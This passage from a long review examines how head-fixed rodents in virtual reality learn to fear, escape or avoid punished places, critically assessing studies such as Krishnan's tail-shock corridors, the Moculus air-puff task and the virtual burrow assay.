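The recordings show that place cells fire in virtual worlds, but not that the animal uses them to decide what to do. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by switching on selected place cells when the mouse was in the wrong place on the track. Their mice ran along a 2 m virtual track and had to stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times for sugar water. If a mouse licked more than ten times outside the zone, or ran into the wall at the end, the trial failed and the screen went white for at least ten seconds.

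The neurons carried a light-sensitive protein that makes a cell fire when a laser strikes it. In each session, the researchers first recorded for 15 minutes to find which cells had place fields and where those fields were. They then chose one group of cells and activated it each time the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. In a typical session targeting place cells, about 14 of the targeted cells responded.

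When the researchers activated place cells whose fields lay in the reward zone, the mice licked more at the stimulation point, well before they reached the zone. Activating cells with fields near the start of the track did not increase licking there, and neither did activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells. Mice ran past the reward zone more often when start-zone cells were activated than when reward-zone cells were, as though they had not yet run that far.

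The mouse also stops, licks and drinks in the reward zone, so some of the cells might signal the reward or the licking instead of the location, though that would make the overshooting harder to explain. The laser probably also activated some neurons above or below the imaged layer, but the sessions with non-place cells make general excitation an unlikely cause. A similar experiment with punishment would activate the cells for a punished stretch of track while the mouse was somewhere safe. If the mouse slowed down or backed away, its avoidance would depend on the map and not just on what it saw.

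In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) first had rats run to a series of visible goals in a virtual arena for about 40 minutes. They used recordings from these runs to train a neural network to estimate each rat's position from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the ball from the scene, so running no longer moved the rat through the arena. Instead, every 100 milliseconds the network converted the rat's hippocampal activity into a location, and the computer moved the rat's viewpoint towards it.

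Three rats reached the goals this way, in 15.1 seconds on average, against 6.9 when running. The processing added a few seconds. Their routes headed towards the goals, and when the researchers shuffled the goal positions in the data, the same routes would have taken much longer to reach them. In 10 of 161 trials the rat reached the goal efficiently while staying still. In a second task, the rats stayed in one place and used the same activity to move a virtual object to a goal and hold it there. A fourth rat failed at both tasks, so this is a demonstration in a few animals. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports a similar result without a visible goal. The rats in that study learned to produce the activity pattern of a distant location because they were rewarded for it.

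Lai and colleagues rewarded their rats with liquid and did not punish them. But in principle, the same set-up could test whether a rat steers its viewpoint away from a location where it is punished, without using its legs. This would replace part of the body's role in a place test.

### What a weak map would do to a place test

If a mouse receives air puffs in one stretch of a virtual corridor and later runs through that stretch at its usual speed, it may not have minded the puffs, or it may have minded them but failed to learn where they happened. A mouse with a vague map of the corridor might even slow down along the whole corridor, which an experimenter could mistake for stress or fatigue.

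The distance code that Ravassard and colleagues found could lead a rat to avoid the wrong place. A rat punished 50 cm from the left end while running right might hesitate 50 cm from the right end on its way back. An experimenter who measured only the time it spent in the punished zone would then underestimate what it had learned. On a one-way track that restarts after each lap, like the one Isaacson and colleagues used, position and distance run are the same, so the test cannot distinguish a mouse that avoids a place from one that stops after running a certain distance.

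Tests with two virtual rooms have a related weakness. Aronov and Tank's two squares differed in almost everything visible except shape and size, yet the cells fired in similar positions in both. Giving a punished room and a safe room different shapes as well as different wallpaper would probably make them more distinct to the hippocampus.

A weak map need not prevent avoidance. Aghajan's rats kept away from the virtual edge, and *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task* reports that animals with hippocampal damage still learn to alternate between the arms of a maze, but more slowly. Shocks may also improve the map. *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality* reports that mice shocked in virtual corridors had more place cells and narrower place fields afterwards. A poor virtual world would therefore most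 likely slow learning, and a short experiment could easily miss avoidance that a longer one would find.

Experimenters can check for a weak map by rewarding a second group of mice at the spot where the first group is punished. If the rewarded mice learn to lick there, mice can evidently locate the spot on that track. If the punished mice still run through it after the same amount of training, a weak map is a less likely explanation, and it is more reasonable to conclude that they did not much mind the punisher.

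## Fear of a virtual place after real shocks and air puffs

The rodents on the virtual tracks described so far worked for water or sugar water. To find out whether rodents can also learn to fear a place that exists only on a screen, experimenters use contextual fear conditioning, in which they shock an animal in one setting and later measure its fear when it returns there. In the version that uses an ordinary box, a mouse gets a few foot shocks and goes back to its cage. When it returns to the box the next day, it freezes, meaning it stops moving almost completely. The experimenter compares this with its behaviour in a second box where it was not shocked.

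Freezing is harder to use as a sign of fear in head-fixed mice, because a mouse on a treadmill may stand still for many reasons. Some researchers have therefore looked for a different sign, while others have kept measuring freezing but selected mice that rarely stop.

### Air puffs and suppressed licking

Lovett-Barron, Kaifosh and colleagues (2014), in *Dendritic Inhibition in the Hippocampus Supports Fear Learning*, measured licking rather than freezing, which they considered a problematic measure in head-fixed mice. They trained thirsty mice on a treadmill to lick for small drops of water, then exposed them to two settings over three consecutive days. Each setting was a combination of real sounds, lights, smells and textures, not a virtual place. On the second day the mice received puffs of air in one setting. On the third day they licked less in that setting, while their licking in the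 other did not fall.

The researchers then tested whether this learning depended on the same brain regions as fear conditioning in a box. They gave neurons in either the upper hippocampus or the amygdala, a region that links settings with threats, an engineered channel that shuts the cells down for 15 to 20 minutes after an injection of a matching drug. Mice injected before the air puffs showed no fear of the setting a day later, when the drug had worn off. Earlier studies had found that freely moving animals also need both regions for fear conditioning.

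Silencing inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus that contain the protein somatostatin prevented learning in head-fixed mice that received air puffs, as measured by licking, and in freely moving mice that received foot shocks, as measured by freezing. Silencing inhibitory neurons that contain parvalbumin had no effect on learning in either group. Since each intervention had the same effect on both measures, suppressed licking in a head-fixed mouse probably reflects much the same memory as freezing in a box.

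Researchers also use lick suppression outside head-fixed experiments. In *Serotonin 5-HT2C receptor knockout in mice attenuates fear responses*, mice drank from tubes in an ordinary conditioning chamber, received six foot shocks there, and were later tested there on how much they drank. An opaque sheet kept them away from the tubes during the shocks, so they could not connect the shocks with drinking. Lovett-Barron's mice, by contrast, had water in the same setting as the air puffs. Krishnan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality*, object that this design mixes reward with punishment and makes the result harder to interpret. The comparison between settings partly answers the objection, because a mouse that had only learned to distrust the water spout should have licked less in both.

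According to Krishnan and colleagues, Rajasethupathy and colleagues (2015), in *Projections from neocortex mediate top-down control of memory retrieval*, also conditioned head-fixed mice with air puffs and measured licking. Ratigan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *A thalamic-hippocampal CA1 signal for contextual fear memory suppression, extinction, and discrimination*, cite both this experiment and the 2014 one as attempts at fear conditioning in virtual reality. That description overstates what the 2014 experiment did, so it is weak evidence that the 2015 mice were in a fully rendered world. The clearest evidence that mice can fear a virtual place comes from Ratigan's and Krishnan's experiments, which they ran in the same laboratory at the University of Chicago.

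### Shocks in virtual corridors

Ratigan and colleagues trained thirsty male mice to run along a virtual corridor for water until they ran about four laps a minute. They then stopped giving water and introduced the mice to two new corridors with different patterns and objects. Each mouse wore a "tail-coat", a sleeve of conductive cloth around the tail. Once the mice were used to both corridors, the researchers gave them six one-second shocks of 0.6 milliamps in one of the corridors, 20 to 26 seconds apart. Each shock made the mice sprint. The shocks were spread evenly along the track, so no stretch was more dangerous than another.

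On each of the next three days the mice spent about five minutes in each corridor, wearing the tail-coat but receiving no shocks. On the first of these days, the 20 mice spent 32.7 percentage points more of their time freezing in the shocked corridor than they had before the shocks. The increase in the safe corridor was 8.7 points, which was not significant. Freezes lasted 5.9 seconds on average in the shocked corridor and 4.6 in the safe one. The mice froze about equally at all points along the track, and when they ran, they ran as fast as before. By the third day they froze about as much in one corridor as in the other. A separate group that went through the same procedure without shocks did not freeze more on later days.

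Ratigan and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes a mouse stop freezing. Earlier work in freely moving animals had shown that the nucleus reuniens, a small region in the middle of the thalamus, helps fear fade after shocks stop and keeps it from spreading to safe settings. The researchers gave nine mice an engineered receptor in the neurons that run from this region to the hippocampus. About half an hour before the first test, they injected a drug that silences cells with that receptor.

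The silenced mice froze much more. In the shocked corridor their freezing rose 58.5 points above its earlier level, against 32.7 in mice with the pathway intact, and the average freeze lasted 16.2 seconds instead of 5.9. In the safe corridor it rose 31.0 points. To measure how well the mice distinguished the corridors, the researchers calculated:

discrimination = (F(shocked) − F(safe)) / (F(shocked) + F(safe))

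where F is the percentage of time spent freezing in each corridor. This index fell from 37.7% in the intact mice to 14.2% in the silenced ones. The next day, with the drug gone, the silenced mice still froze more than the others in the shocked corridor, but no longer in the safe one. Ratigan and colleagues also recorded the activity of the fibres themselves in ten intact mice. Before the shocks, the fibres were about as active when a mouse was running as when it was still. Afterwards they were more active during freezes. So the pathway seems to do for fear of a virtual corridor what earlier studies suggested the nucleus reuniens does for fear of a real box.

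To check whether the drug had simply made the mice sluggish, the researchers turned the screens dark for about five minutes after the two corridors. In the dark, the silenced mice froze only 4.3% of the time, and intact mice also froze less than 5% of the time. This is also good evidence that the fear was tied to what was on the screens, because the mice were still on the treadmill with their heads fixed and only the picture was gone. However, the dark session always came last, so some of the fear may have worn off by then.

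### Selecting mice that keep running

Krishnan and colleagues describe the method in more detail and compare three versions of it. A mouse had to pass three stages before the experiment began, running more than three laps a minute at each:

1. For 30 minutes a day, it ran along a 2 m virtual corridor for a drop of water at the end of each lap. About 60% of mice reached the required speed, usually after 10 to 14 days.
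2. It did the same wearing the tail-coat, which the researchers made from a patch of denim, conductive tape and snap fasteners. Some mice slowed down or refused to move, and about 20% did not recover enough speed.
3. It ran with the tail-coat on and no water.

About 40% of the mice reached the experiment. In Ratigan's study, which had a slightly higher speed cutoff, 46 of 79 did. Twenty of the other 33 never ran fast enough for water, and the remaining 13 stopped running enough once the water was gone and the tail-coat was on.

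The selection is necessary because extra freezing would be hard to see in a mouse that often rests. Krishnan and colleagues selected the mice entirely before the shocks and excluded none for their behaviour afterwards, so the selection cannot have produced a difference between the shocked and safe corridors. But the results describe only mice that ran readily without a reward and tolerated a device on the tail. These mice may have been less easily frightened than most, or so used to running that they were less likely to freeze. In either case, the results would understate how much an ordinary mouse learns to fear a virtual corridor.

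The sample was also mostly male. Females weighed only about 16 g after water restriction and tolerated the tail-coat less well. Only four completed the tests. Ratigan and colleagues used only males, partly for the same reason.

### Three versions of the experiment

In all three versions, the mice explored two corridors, then received shocks in one of them, and returned to both the next day without shocks or water. Krishnan and colleagues counted a mouse as freezing whenever its treadmill speed was zero. The percentages below are the average share of a lap that the mice spent freezing on the day after the shocks.

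| | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Safe corridor | The familiar training corridor | New | New |
| Shocks | 4–12, at 0.5–1.2 mA, 60 s apart | 6, at 1 mA, 60 s apart | 6, at 0.6 mA, 20–26 s apart |
| Tail-coat during the test | Off | Off | On |
| First lap, shocked corridor | 25.1% | 16.1% | 19.7% |
| First lap, safe corridor | 15.9% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
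| All laps, shocked corridor | 23.5% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| All laps, safe corridor | 17.5% | 20.5% | 15.3% |

Protocol 1 produced the largest first-lap difference in freezing, about nine percentage points. The lap times are more informative, at 41.2 seconds in the shocked corridor and 14.8 in the familiar one. Multiplying these times by the freezing percentages gives roughly ten seconds of freezing in the shocked corridor and just over two in the familiar one, so freezing accounts for only about eight of the 26 extra seconds. For the rest of the extra time, the mice were moving, but they crept, hesitated or backed up, which Krishnan and colleagues call "avoidance-like" behaviours.

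Individual mice varied a good deal. Of the 12 mice in protocol 1 that received six shocks at 1 mA, seven froze more in the shocked corridor, three froze more in the familiar one, and two froze about equally in both. Krishnan and colleagues note that freely moving mice vary in a similar way, but we can still learn little about any single animal from this test. Mice that received six shocks at 1 mA froze more, and distinguished the corridors better, than mice that received six at 0.6 mA.

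Protocol 1 also has a design flaw. The mice had spent weeks earning water in the safe corridor, and a mouse that has just been shocked might be wary of whichever corridor it knows less well. Protocol 2 removed this problem by making both corridors new, and most of the effect disappeared. On the first lap, the mice froze more in the shocked corridor and took longer to finish it (25.7 seconds against 14.3), but over the whole session neither freezing (p = 0.74) nor lap time (p = 0.56) differed significantly between the corridors.

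Even the first-lap difference in protocol 2 is less clear than it looks, because about half of it came from the mice freezing less in the safe corridor. Compared with the day before, freezing on that lap rose by 5.0 points in the shocked corridor and fell by 5.2 in the safe one, though the fall was not quite significant. One of the journal's reviewers concluded that protocol 2 showed no clear evidence of learning.

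Another reviewer doubted that fear could fade after one lap, or about half a minute, because this never happens in freely moving mice. Krishnan and colleagues replied that a mouse that finishes a lap without a shock has inspected the whole virtual track and may conclude that it is now safe, whereas a mouse in a box takes longer to explore everything. But the mice also ran laps in the other two protocols, where their fear lasted longer, so something else must have contributed. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the two corridors had the same smells, sounds and treadmill surface and differed only in appearance, which may have made them hard to tell apart, especially in protocol 2. The reviewers also suggested that the extra day of exploring without shocks may have weakened later learning, or that the mice may have linked their memories of the two corridors because they saw both shortly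 before the shocks. Krishnan and colleagues doubt that linked memories were the cause, because mice in all three protocols saw both corridors on the day of the shocks.

In protocol 3 the researchers gave the shocks closer together and left the tail-coat on during the test. The difference between the corridors returned and lasted beyond the first lap. Because they made both changes at once, we cannot tell from this experiment which one mattered. They also lowered the shock to 0.6 mA, which they expected to reduce the difference. A reviewer argued that the weaker shock might instead explain the improvement, because less fear might have spread to the safe corridor. Krishnan and colleagues replied that in protocol 1 a weaker shock had made mice worse at distinguishing the corridors. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on only eight mice at 0.6 mA and on a version with a familiar safe corridor.

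Because the tail-coat stayed on during the test, the mouse could still feel the device that had shocked it. The coat cannot explain why mice froze more in one corridor than in the other, since they wore it in both. But it probably contributed to the small rise in freezing in the safe corridor, 2.7 points above the level before the shocks. If the coat caused the difference between protocols 2 and 3, a picture alone may be a weak reminder of a shock.

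The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ratigan and colleagues used Protocol 3, with the same shocks and the same number of mice, but their mice froze 32.7 percentage points more in the shocked corridor than before the shocks, compared with 10.3 points for Krishnan's. This may be partly because Krishnan and colleagues calculated freezing lap by lap, while Ratigan and colleagues calculated it as a share of time. For example, a mouse might run nine 15-second laps without stopping, then take 165 seconds over a tenth, frozen for 150 of them. It would be frozen for half of the five-minute session, but its average across laps would be only 9%. Averaging across laps therefore gives little weight to long freezes, which presumably reflect the most fear. The two groups of mice may also overlap, since both consisted of 20 males from the same laboratory, so the two papers should not count as independent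 confirmation.

### Controls and the fading of fear

Mice have little reason to run on a treadmill without water, so they might stop more often over time because they lose interest. To test this, Krishnan and colleagues put seven mice through protocol 1 without shocks. Their freezing did not increase over the following days, so the lack of water is unlikely to explain the extra freezing in the shocked mice.

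Fear faded at different rates in the three versions. In protocol 1, first-lap freezing in the shocked corridor was 13.0 points above its earlier level on the first test day and 3.4 points above it on the second, when the difference was no longer significant. Freezing over all laps fell back on the second day, rose again on the third, and was no longer significantly above its earlier level on the fourth. In protocol 3, it was 10.3, 8.8 and 4.3 points above its earlier level on the three test days, and the difference was still significant on the last.

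The mice in protocol 1 also began to freeze more in the familiar corridor, reaching 4.9 points above the earlier level by the fourth day. The unshocked mice did not. Krishnan and colleagues think fear may have spread to the safe corridor, as sometimes happens in freely moving animals, but they also acknowledge that earlier training with water may have played a part.

The clearest results from such a test come from the first lap of the first day, and each lap without a shock gives the mouse more evidence that the place is safe. Repeated tests on the same mouse would therefore measure how quickly it stops being afraid as well as how afraid it was.

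### What happened to the place cells

In eight mice from protocol 1, Krishnan and colleagues imaged the same hippocampal neurons before, during and after conditioning. Many place cells changed where they fired between the day of the shocks and the next day. Earlier studies of freely moving animals had also found such remapping after fear conditioning. Krishnan and colleagues found about as much of it in the safe corridor as in the shocked one, whereas in a 2004 study by Moita and colleagues, rats' place cells stayed more stable in the safe setting.

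Krishnan and colleagues offer two explanations. Moita's rats were foraging for food throughout, while the mice had recently lost their water reward, which by itself makes the hippocampal map less stable. Moita's group also left an hour between conditioning and the test, while the mice had a day, including sleep. If either explanation is right, remapping is a poor sign of fear in this experiment.

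By contrast, the number of place cells increased and their fields narrowed only in the shocked corridor. The narrowing matches an earlier finding in freely moving mice. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that narrower fields may help an animal distinguish a dangerous place from a safe one. However, in protocol 1 the shocked corridor was also the new one, so some of the narrowing may have come from a second day of experience with it and not from the shocks. A reviewer noted that the researchers did not try to link the neural changes to how much individual mice froze.

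### Whether a still mouse is a frightened mouse

The reviewers mainly questioned the word "freezing". One wrote that a mouse with no water to run for might sit "immobile, not necessarily freezing per se". Another thought the videos showed mice backing away or stopping, and asked for recordings of muscle activity or heart rate, which would help distinguish a frightened mouse from a resting one.

In response, Krishnan and colleagues changed their definition of freezing from any speed below 1 cm per second to a speed of zero. They also added the unshocked mice and a video that shows the behaviour more clearly. They agreed that bodily measurements would help but left them for later work.

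The unshocked mice show that loss of water alone does not produce the increase, which at least partly addresses the first reviewer's point. The stricter threshold is less helpful because it excludes slow walking but not resting. In protocol 2, the mice stood still for about a fifth of the average lap even in the safe corridor, and for at least as much before they had received any shocks. Most of the stillness in these experiments is therefore not fear of a particular corridor, and the evidence for such fear is the increase over that background.

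Freezing is easier to tell from ordinary stillness when the threat is a tone. In *Activity-dependent organization of prefrontal hub-networks for associative learning and signal transformation*, researchers paired a tone with foot shocks in head-fixed mice on a running disc. They distinguished mice that were "spontaneously stationary" from mice that showed a "freezing-like response" to the tone. A tone has a clear start, so the experimenter can see whether the mouse stops at that moment. A virtual corridor is present the whole time, and the nearest equivalent is the moment it first appears. Krishnan and colleagues report that mice slowed, froze or backed up as soon as the corridor where they had been shocked appeared, which may be why the first lap gives the clearest results.

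Even if the stillness were not true freezing, the mice's different behavior in the shocked corridor would still show that they remembered something about it. The stillness would be weaker evidence of fear, though, because researchers established freezing as a sign of fear in freely moving animals, where it looks much the same across experiments. For an avoidance test, creeping and backing up may be more useful than freezing, because a mouse that backs up is at least moving away from what lies ahead.

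### Fear of a corridor and avoidance of a place

These experiments simulated only one part of a pain test, the place. The shocks were real, and the mice could not reduce them by running, stopping or backing up. No part of the corridor was safer than the rest, so the mice learned that the whole setting was dangerous.

The computer put Krishnan's mice in one corridor or the other for a fixed time, so they could not choose between the two as a rat can choose between the compartments of a conditioning box. A frightened mouse also took nearly three times as long to get through the corridor where it had been shocked as through the safe one. A place avoidance test, which scores time spent, would therefore make the mouse seem to prefer the corridor where it had been shocked. To test avoidance in this set-up, an experimenter would have to let the mouse choose, for example between two virtual arms,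 or measure how far it goes before turning back.

As in conditioned place avoidance, though, the mice were tested without shocks, so they were responding to something they remembered. In Ratigan's dark sessions, without the picture, the response largely disappeared. Evidently, a virtual place can remind mice of a real punishment.

The results do not separate fear from pain. A mouse freezes in anticipation of a shock, perhaps because earlier shocks hurt, startled it, or were beyond its control. More freezing after a stronger shock is consistent with all three explanations. Lovett-Barron's mice learned to fear a setting after puffs of air, which are unpleasant but may not be painful, so learned fear of a place may not require pain. The mice's sprint after each tail shock shows that they detected it but, like paw withdrawal, does not show that they found it unpleasant.

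Lovett-Barron and colleagues used light to silence the somatostatin neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving mice only during each of two foot shocks, and the mice froze less a day later. Silencing the same neurons 30 seconds before each shock had no such effect. A researcher could use the same timing to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that seems to make pain unpleasant, while a head-fixed mouse receives shocks in a virtual corridor. If the mouse still sprinted after each shock but later showed less fear of the corridor, the unpleasantness of the shocks would probably be part of what it had learned. If its fear were unchanged, the result would be harder to interpret, because rats with cingulate damage in Gao and colleagues' 2004 study still avoided a real place where they had received shocks.

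## Escaping and avoiding a punished place in virtual reality

The mice in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments learned to fear a virtual corridor, but nothing they did could stop the shocks. Avoidance also requires that the animal's actions change what happens to it. An animal escapes a punisher by ending it after it has started, for example by running out of the room. It avoids a punisher when it acts before the punisher starts and so never receives it. An animal can escape by reacting to what it feels, but to avoid a punisher it has to expect one.

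### Yoked controls

If an experimenter puffs air at a mouse whenever it lingers in a striped stretch of virtual corridor, and after half an hour the mouse runs through the stripes faster, it may have learned that running gets it out. But air puffs also startle mice into running, so repeated puffs could make the mouse jumpy and faster everywhere. The mouse might also run when it sees the stripes because puffs usually follow them, whether or not running helps it avoid the puffs.

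A yoked control tests these explanations. The experimenter runs mice in pairs, and the behaviour of one mouse, the master, determines when the puffs come. Its partner gets puffs of the same strength and length at the same times, whatever it is doing. If masters come to leave the stripes sooner and their partners do not, the puffs alone cannot explain the change.

In virtual reality the experimenter also has to decide what the partner sees. If the partner runs along its own corridor, it gets puffs at arbitrary points, so it can learn neither that the stripes are dangerous nor that running helps. If it watches a replay of the master's corridor, it sees the same stripes followed by the same puffs, and the only difference is that its running changes nothing. The replay is a better test of whether the action matters, but a scene that doesn't respond to the mouse's running is odd, and that may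 make the mouse run less.

Yoking could also make the two groups behave differently even if no mouse had learned anything, because mice differ in temperament. A jumpy master runs off at the first puff, so it and its partner both get few. A calm master sits through many, and its partner gets as many, even if that partner is jumpy. Jumpy mice therefore sometimes receive far more puffs as partners than they would as masters. Measuring each mouse's reaction to a few puffs beforehand and pairing mice that react alike would reduce the problem.

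### The Moculus air-puff task

*Moculus* (Judák, Dobos and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of head-fixed mice acting to escape a punished virtual place. The Moculus headset, a rival to MouseGoggles, shows each eye a slightly different picture, which gives the scene depth. The mice ran along an endless virtual corridor with plain grey patterning, and about every 20 seconds the computer teleported them into a striped zone. If the stripes were at one angle, the mouse had 3.5 seconds to run out before mild air puffs began. The puffs lasted 0.4 seconds each and came every 0.8 seconds until the mouse left. Stripes at another angle marked a control zone with no puffs.

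Judák and colleagues compared running speeds just before the puffs were due, so the puffs could not directly cause any difference. In the first ten minutes, the five mice on average sped up about equally towards the end of both zones (P = 0.14). By 30 to 40 minutes they ran faster in both zones than before, and significantly faster in the punished zone than in the control zone (P = 0.023). The difference persisted on later days. Judák and colleagues describe the mice's discrimination between the zones after 40 minutes as partial but significant.

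The researchers also trained mice on the same task with ordinary monitors. To score each mouse, they compared its speed difference between the zones with the differences they got after shuffling the zone labels 1,000 times. The headset mice scored better after 30 to 40 minutes and stayed ahead on later days. But only six mice used headsets and three used monitors, so one slow learner could account for much of the gap. Some of the mice had previously trained on other visual discrimination tasks.

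The headline claim, that mice learn more than 200 times faster in Moculus, warrants more caution. It rests largely on separate tasks in which the mice earned water, and it compares 20 to 30 minutes in the headset with the three to six days that other laboratories' mice needed with monitors. The ratio exceeds 200 only if every hour of those days is counted, including nights, since four days contain 5,760 minutes, or 288 times 20. If the other mice had trained for an hour a day, their training over four to six days would have been only 12 to 18 times as long as 20 minutes in the headset. Performance was also more stable in the first water task than in the air-puff task.

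The mice seem to have avoided the puffs on some trials and escaped them on others. Judák and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex, where activity built up in the seconds before the end of the punished zone. When the build-up was strong, activity rose before the mouse started to run, but when it was weak, the mouse ran first, perhaps because of a puff. That pattern would fit an animal still learning to anticipate the puffs. Judák and colleagues say that the causal link between the visual cortex and running needs further investigation.

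The paper describes no yoked group. The mice also sped up in the control zone, which suggests that the puffs made them more inclined to run in general. The difference in speed between the zones shows that the mice could tell the stripes apart, but not whether they ran because running helped them avoid the puffs or because the stripes had come to trigger running. A yoked mouse that received a replay of another mouse's session would help settle this.

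Krishnan and colleagues' mice slowed down in the corridor where they had received shocks, while Judák's sped up in the zone where they received puffs. The most likely reason is that running got Judák's mice out of the zone but did not help Krishnan's escape, although the difference between a tail shock and a mild puff may also have contributed. Time spent in the punished place would therefore be a more sensible measure for Judák's mice than for Krishnan's, for which it is misleading.

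By the usual definitions, the Moculus task measures real-time place avoidance, because mice still received puffs whenever they were too slow. A session with the puffs switched off would test whether the mice kept leaving early from memory.

Another head-fixed task has no virtual place but measures avoidance more directly. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (2026), mice stood on a foam cylinder and heard a warning sound for up to ten seconds. If they ran at least 5 cm before it ended, the sound stopped and they avoided a puff of air to the base of the tail, which otherwise lasted up to five seconds. Mice typically avoided the puff on at least 60% of trials by the third or fourth day. The researchers then raised the required distance in steps of 5 cm, starting at 25 cm, and used the longest distance at which a mouse still succeeded as a measure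 of how hard it would work to avoid the puff. An experimenter could similarly raise the distance needed to leave a virtual zone by lowering the gain.

### Retreating into a tube

All these tasks require the mouse to run, but a frightened mouse outside the laboratory would often go back into its burrow. In *A virtual burrow assay for head-fixed mice*, Fink, Axel and Schoonover (2019) gave head-fixed mice a way to do this. The burrow is a real tube around the mouse's body that slides back and forth on nearly frictionless bearings. It is "virtual" only in the sense that it comes to the mouse, which enters by gripping the tube and pulling it up around itself without moving its head.

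Every mouse did this immediately, without training or earlier experience of head fixation. When a motor pulled the tube back, the mice resisted, some with a force of more than three times their body weight. They soon stopped resisting, and within one to three minutes would hold the tube in the outside position for more than 15 seconds at a time. The experimenters could then present something unpleasant and see whether the mouse withdrew.

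A strong air puff to the snout made all five mice pull the tube up on every trial, after an average of 18.5 milliseconds. A weak puff produced only a flinch. Fink and colleagues then checked whether the mice were heading for shelter or backing away from the air. When they aimed the puff at the hindquarters, the mice still withdrew into the tube, moving towards the source of the puff. When they replaced the tube with an open platform, the mice hardly moved it (a median of 0.2 mm for puffs to the snout, compared with 14.9 mm with the tube).

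The mice also retreated from a smell they had learned to fear. Fink and colleagues paired one odour with foot shocks in an ordinary chamber and presented another there without shocks. The next day, with no shocks, they exposed nine head-fixed mice to both odours and to a third the mice had not smelled in the chamber. On the second to seventh presentations, the mice retreated from the odour paired with shocks 72% of the time, from the one presented without them 26%, and from the third 33%.

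The mice took a median of 0.7 seconds to retreat from the odour, far longer than from a puff. Retreats also came later as further presentations passed without a shock, and the share that took more than a second rose from 4.2% in the first three trials to 39% in the last three. Counting retreats alone would not show this delay. The mice sometimes trembled, whether or not they retreated, and in the test after conditioning they trembled only at the odour that had been paired with a shock. Trembling might also help answer the question, raised by Krishnan's reviewers, of whether a still mouse is frightened.

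However, retreat into a tube is not avoidance in the strict sense. The mouse's head stays in place, so withdrawing does not stop a puff to the snout, and nothing the mice did in the chamber had prevented the shocks. Mice also retreated from most unfamiliar odours the first few times, until they got used to them. The tube does give a frightened head-fixed mouse a natural way to respond. If an experimenter put a screen in front of the tube and showed two virtual rooms, one of them previously punished, a retreat from only the punished room would be easier to interpret than a pause on a treadmill.

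### Tests in which the animal chooses where to be

Active place avoidance tests whether a freely moving mouse stays away from a place where it gets shocked. The mouse stands on a round platform 40 cm across that turns once a minute. The shock zone is a 60-degree sector that stays fixed in relation to the room, so if the mouse stands still, the floor carries it into the zone. A mouse that stands still directly opposite the middle of the zone reaches its edge after 25 seconds. In the procedure in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial for the persistence of hippocampal LTP and spatial memory*, a computer checks the mouse's position 30 times a second. Half a second after the mouse enters the zone, the computer gives it a half-second foot shock, then repeats the shock every 1.5 seconds until the mouse leaves. The shock is 0.2 or 0.3 milliamps, the weakest that makes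 the mouse flinch or run.

A mouse that does nothing therefore gets a shock, which makes freezing easy to tell from avoidance. Because the floor turns, smells left on it don't show where the zone is, and the mouse has to rely on landmarks in the room, much as it relies on the picture in a virtual corridor. A memory test is easy to add. In *Phenotypic Differences between the Alzheimer's Disease-Related hAPP-J20 Model and Heterozygous Zbtb20 Knock-Out Mice*, researchers put the mice back for five minutes with the current off, a day after training ended.

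Dvorak, Radwan and colleagues (2018), in *Control of recollection by slow gamma dominating mid-frequency gamma in hippocampus CA1*, looked for signs that mice remember the shock zone before they move away from it. They recorded two rhythms in the hippocampus, a slow one of 30 to 50 cycles a second and a faster one of 70 to 90. The slow rhythm was strongest relative to the fast one one to two seconds before a mouse successfully moved away, but not before failures, when the mouse rode into the zone. During these episodes of slow-rhythm dominance, the place cells represented distant locations around the shock zone, as if the mouse were recalling it. The episodes came about every nine seconds and avoidances only every 26, so Dvorak and colleagues argue that the rhythm reflects recall and not just preparation to move. If the same signal appeared in head-fixed mice, it would help distinguish a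 mouse that remembers a punished place from one that is only startled. However, the hippocampus behaves differently on virtual tracks, so the signal might not appear there.

In active place avoidance, the mouse has no destination. In *An alternative inhibitory avoidance task for studying hippocampus-dependent spatial aversive memory*, Wang, Nomoto and colleagues (2026) gave mice a destination to see whether they would make a detour. Over three days, thirsty mice learned to take the shorter of two paths through a rectangular maze to water. On the fourth day, they got an air puff whenever they passed the middle of that path. The researchers removed one group after three puffs and continued with the other until its mice rarely chose the short path. They tested both groups without puffs six hours later and again after 24 hours.

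The mice trained for longer took the short path less often at both tests, and waited longer before first taking it. At the six-hour test they did not run more slowly or take longer over either path, so fear or poor motivation had not simply slowed them down. When the researchers silenced the hippocampus in other mice shortly before that test, those mice returned to the short path sooner and more often than controls. The comparison between the groups is partly circular, since the experimenters had trained one group until it avoided the short path. The groups also differed in training time and number of puffs, which a yoked partner would have equalised.

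### What head-fixing removes

Place avoidance in a box depends on options that a head-fixed mouse usually lacks, such as choosing whether to enter. A rat in a three-compartment box can stay out of the painful compartment, but the Moculus mice entered the striped zone because the computer put them there. On a one-way track, a mouse can stay out of a zone only by stopping before it, and if the water is further on, the mouse goes without.

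The rat in the box can also settle in the safe compartment and stay there. In the Moculus task, Judák and colleagues tried to prevent passive behaviour by teleporting any mouse that stood still for eight seconds to the middle of a randomly chosen zone. This rule served their purpose, but it punishes staying still in a safe place, which is the behaviour a place avoidance test tries to detect.

Turning is the easiest of the three to restore. A mouse with a fixed heading cannot choose between left and right, but the rotating head holder that Chen and colleagues used lets it turn its body. Even then, according to Krishnan and colleagues, head-fixed mice do not spontaneously explore a virtual track the way free mice explore a new box.

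Three PubMed searches found no published test of place avoidance in rodent virtual reality that uses a painful stimulus. The searches did not specifically target animals with chronic pain or cover preprints or the wider web, so such a test may well exist. The closest human equivalent is a virtual place-avoidance task that Cimadevilla and colleagues published in 2011, which Wang and colleagues cite.

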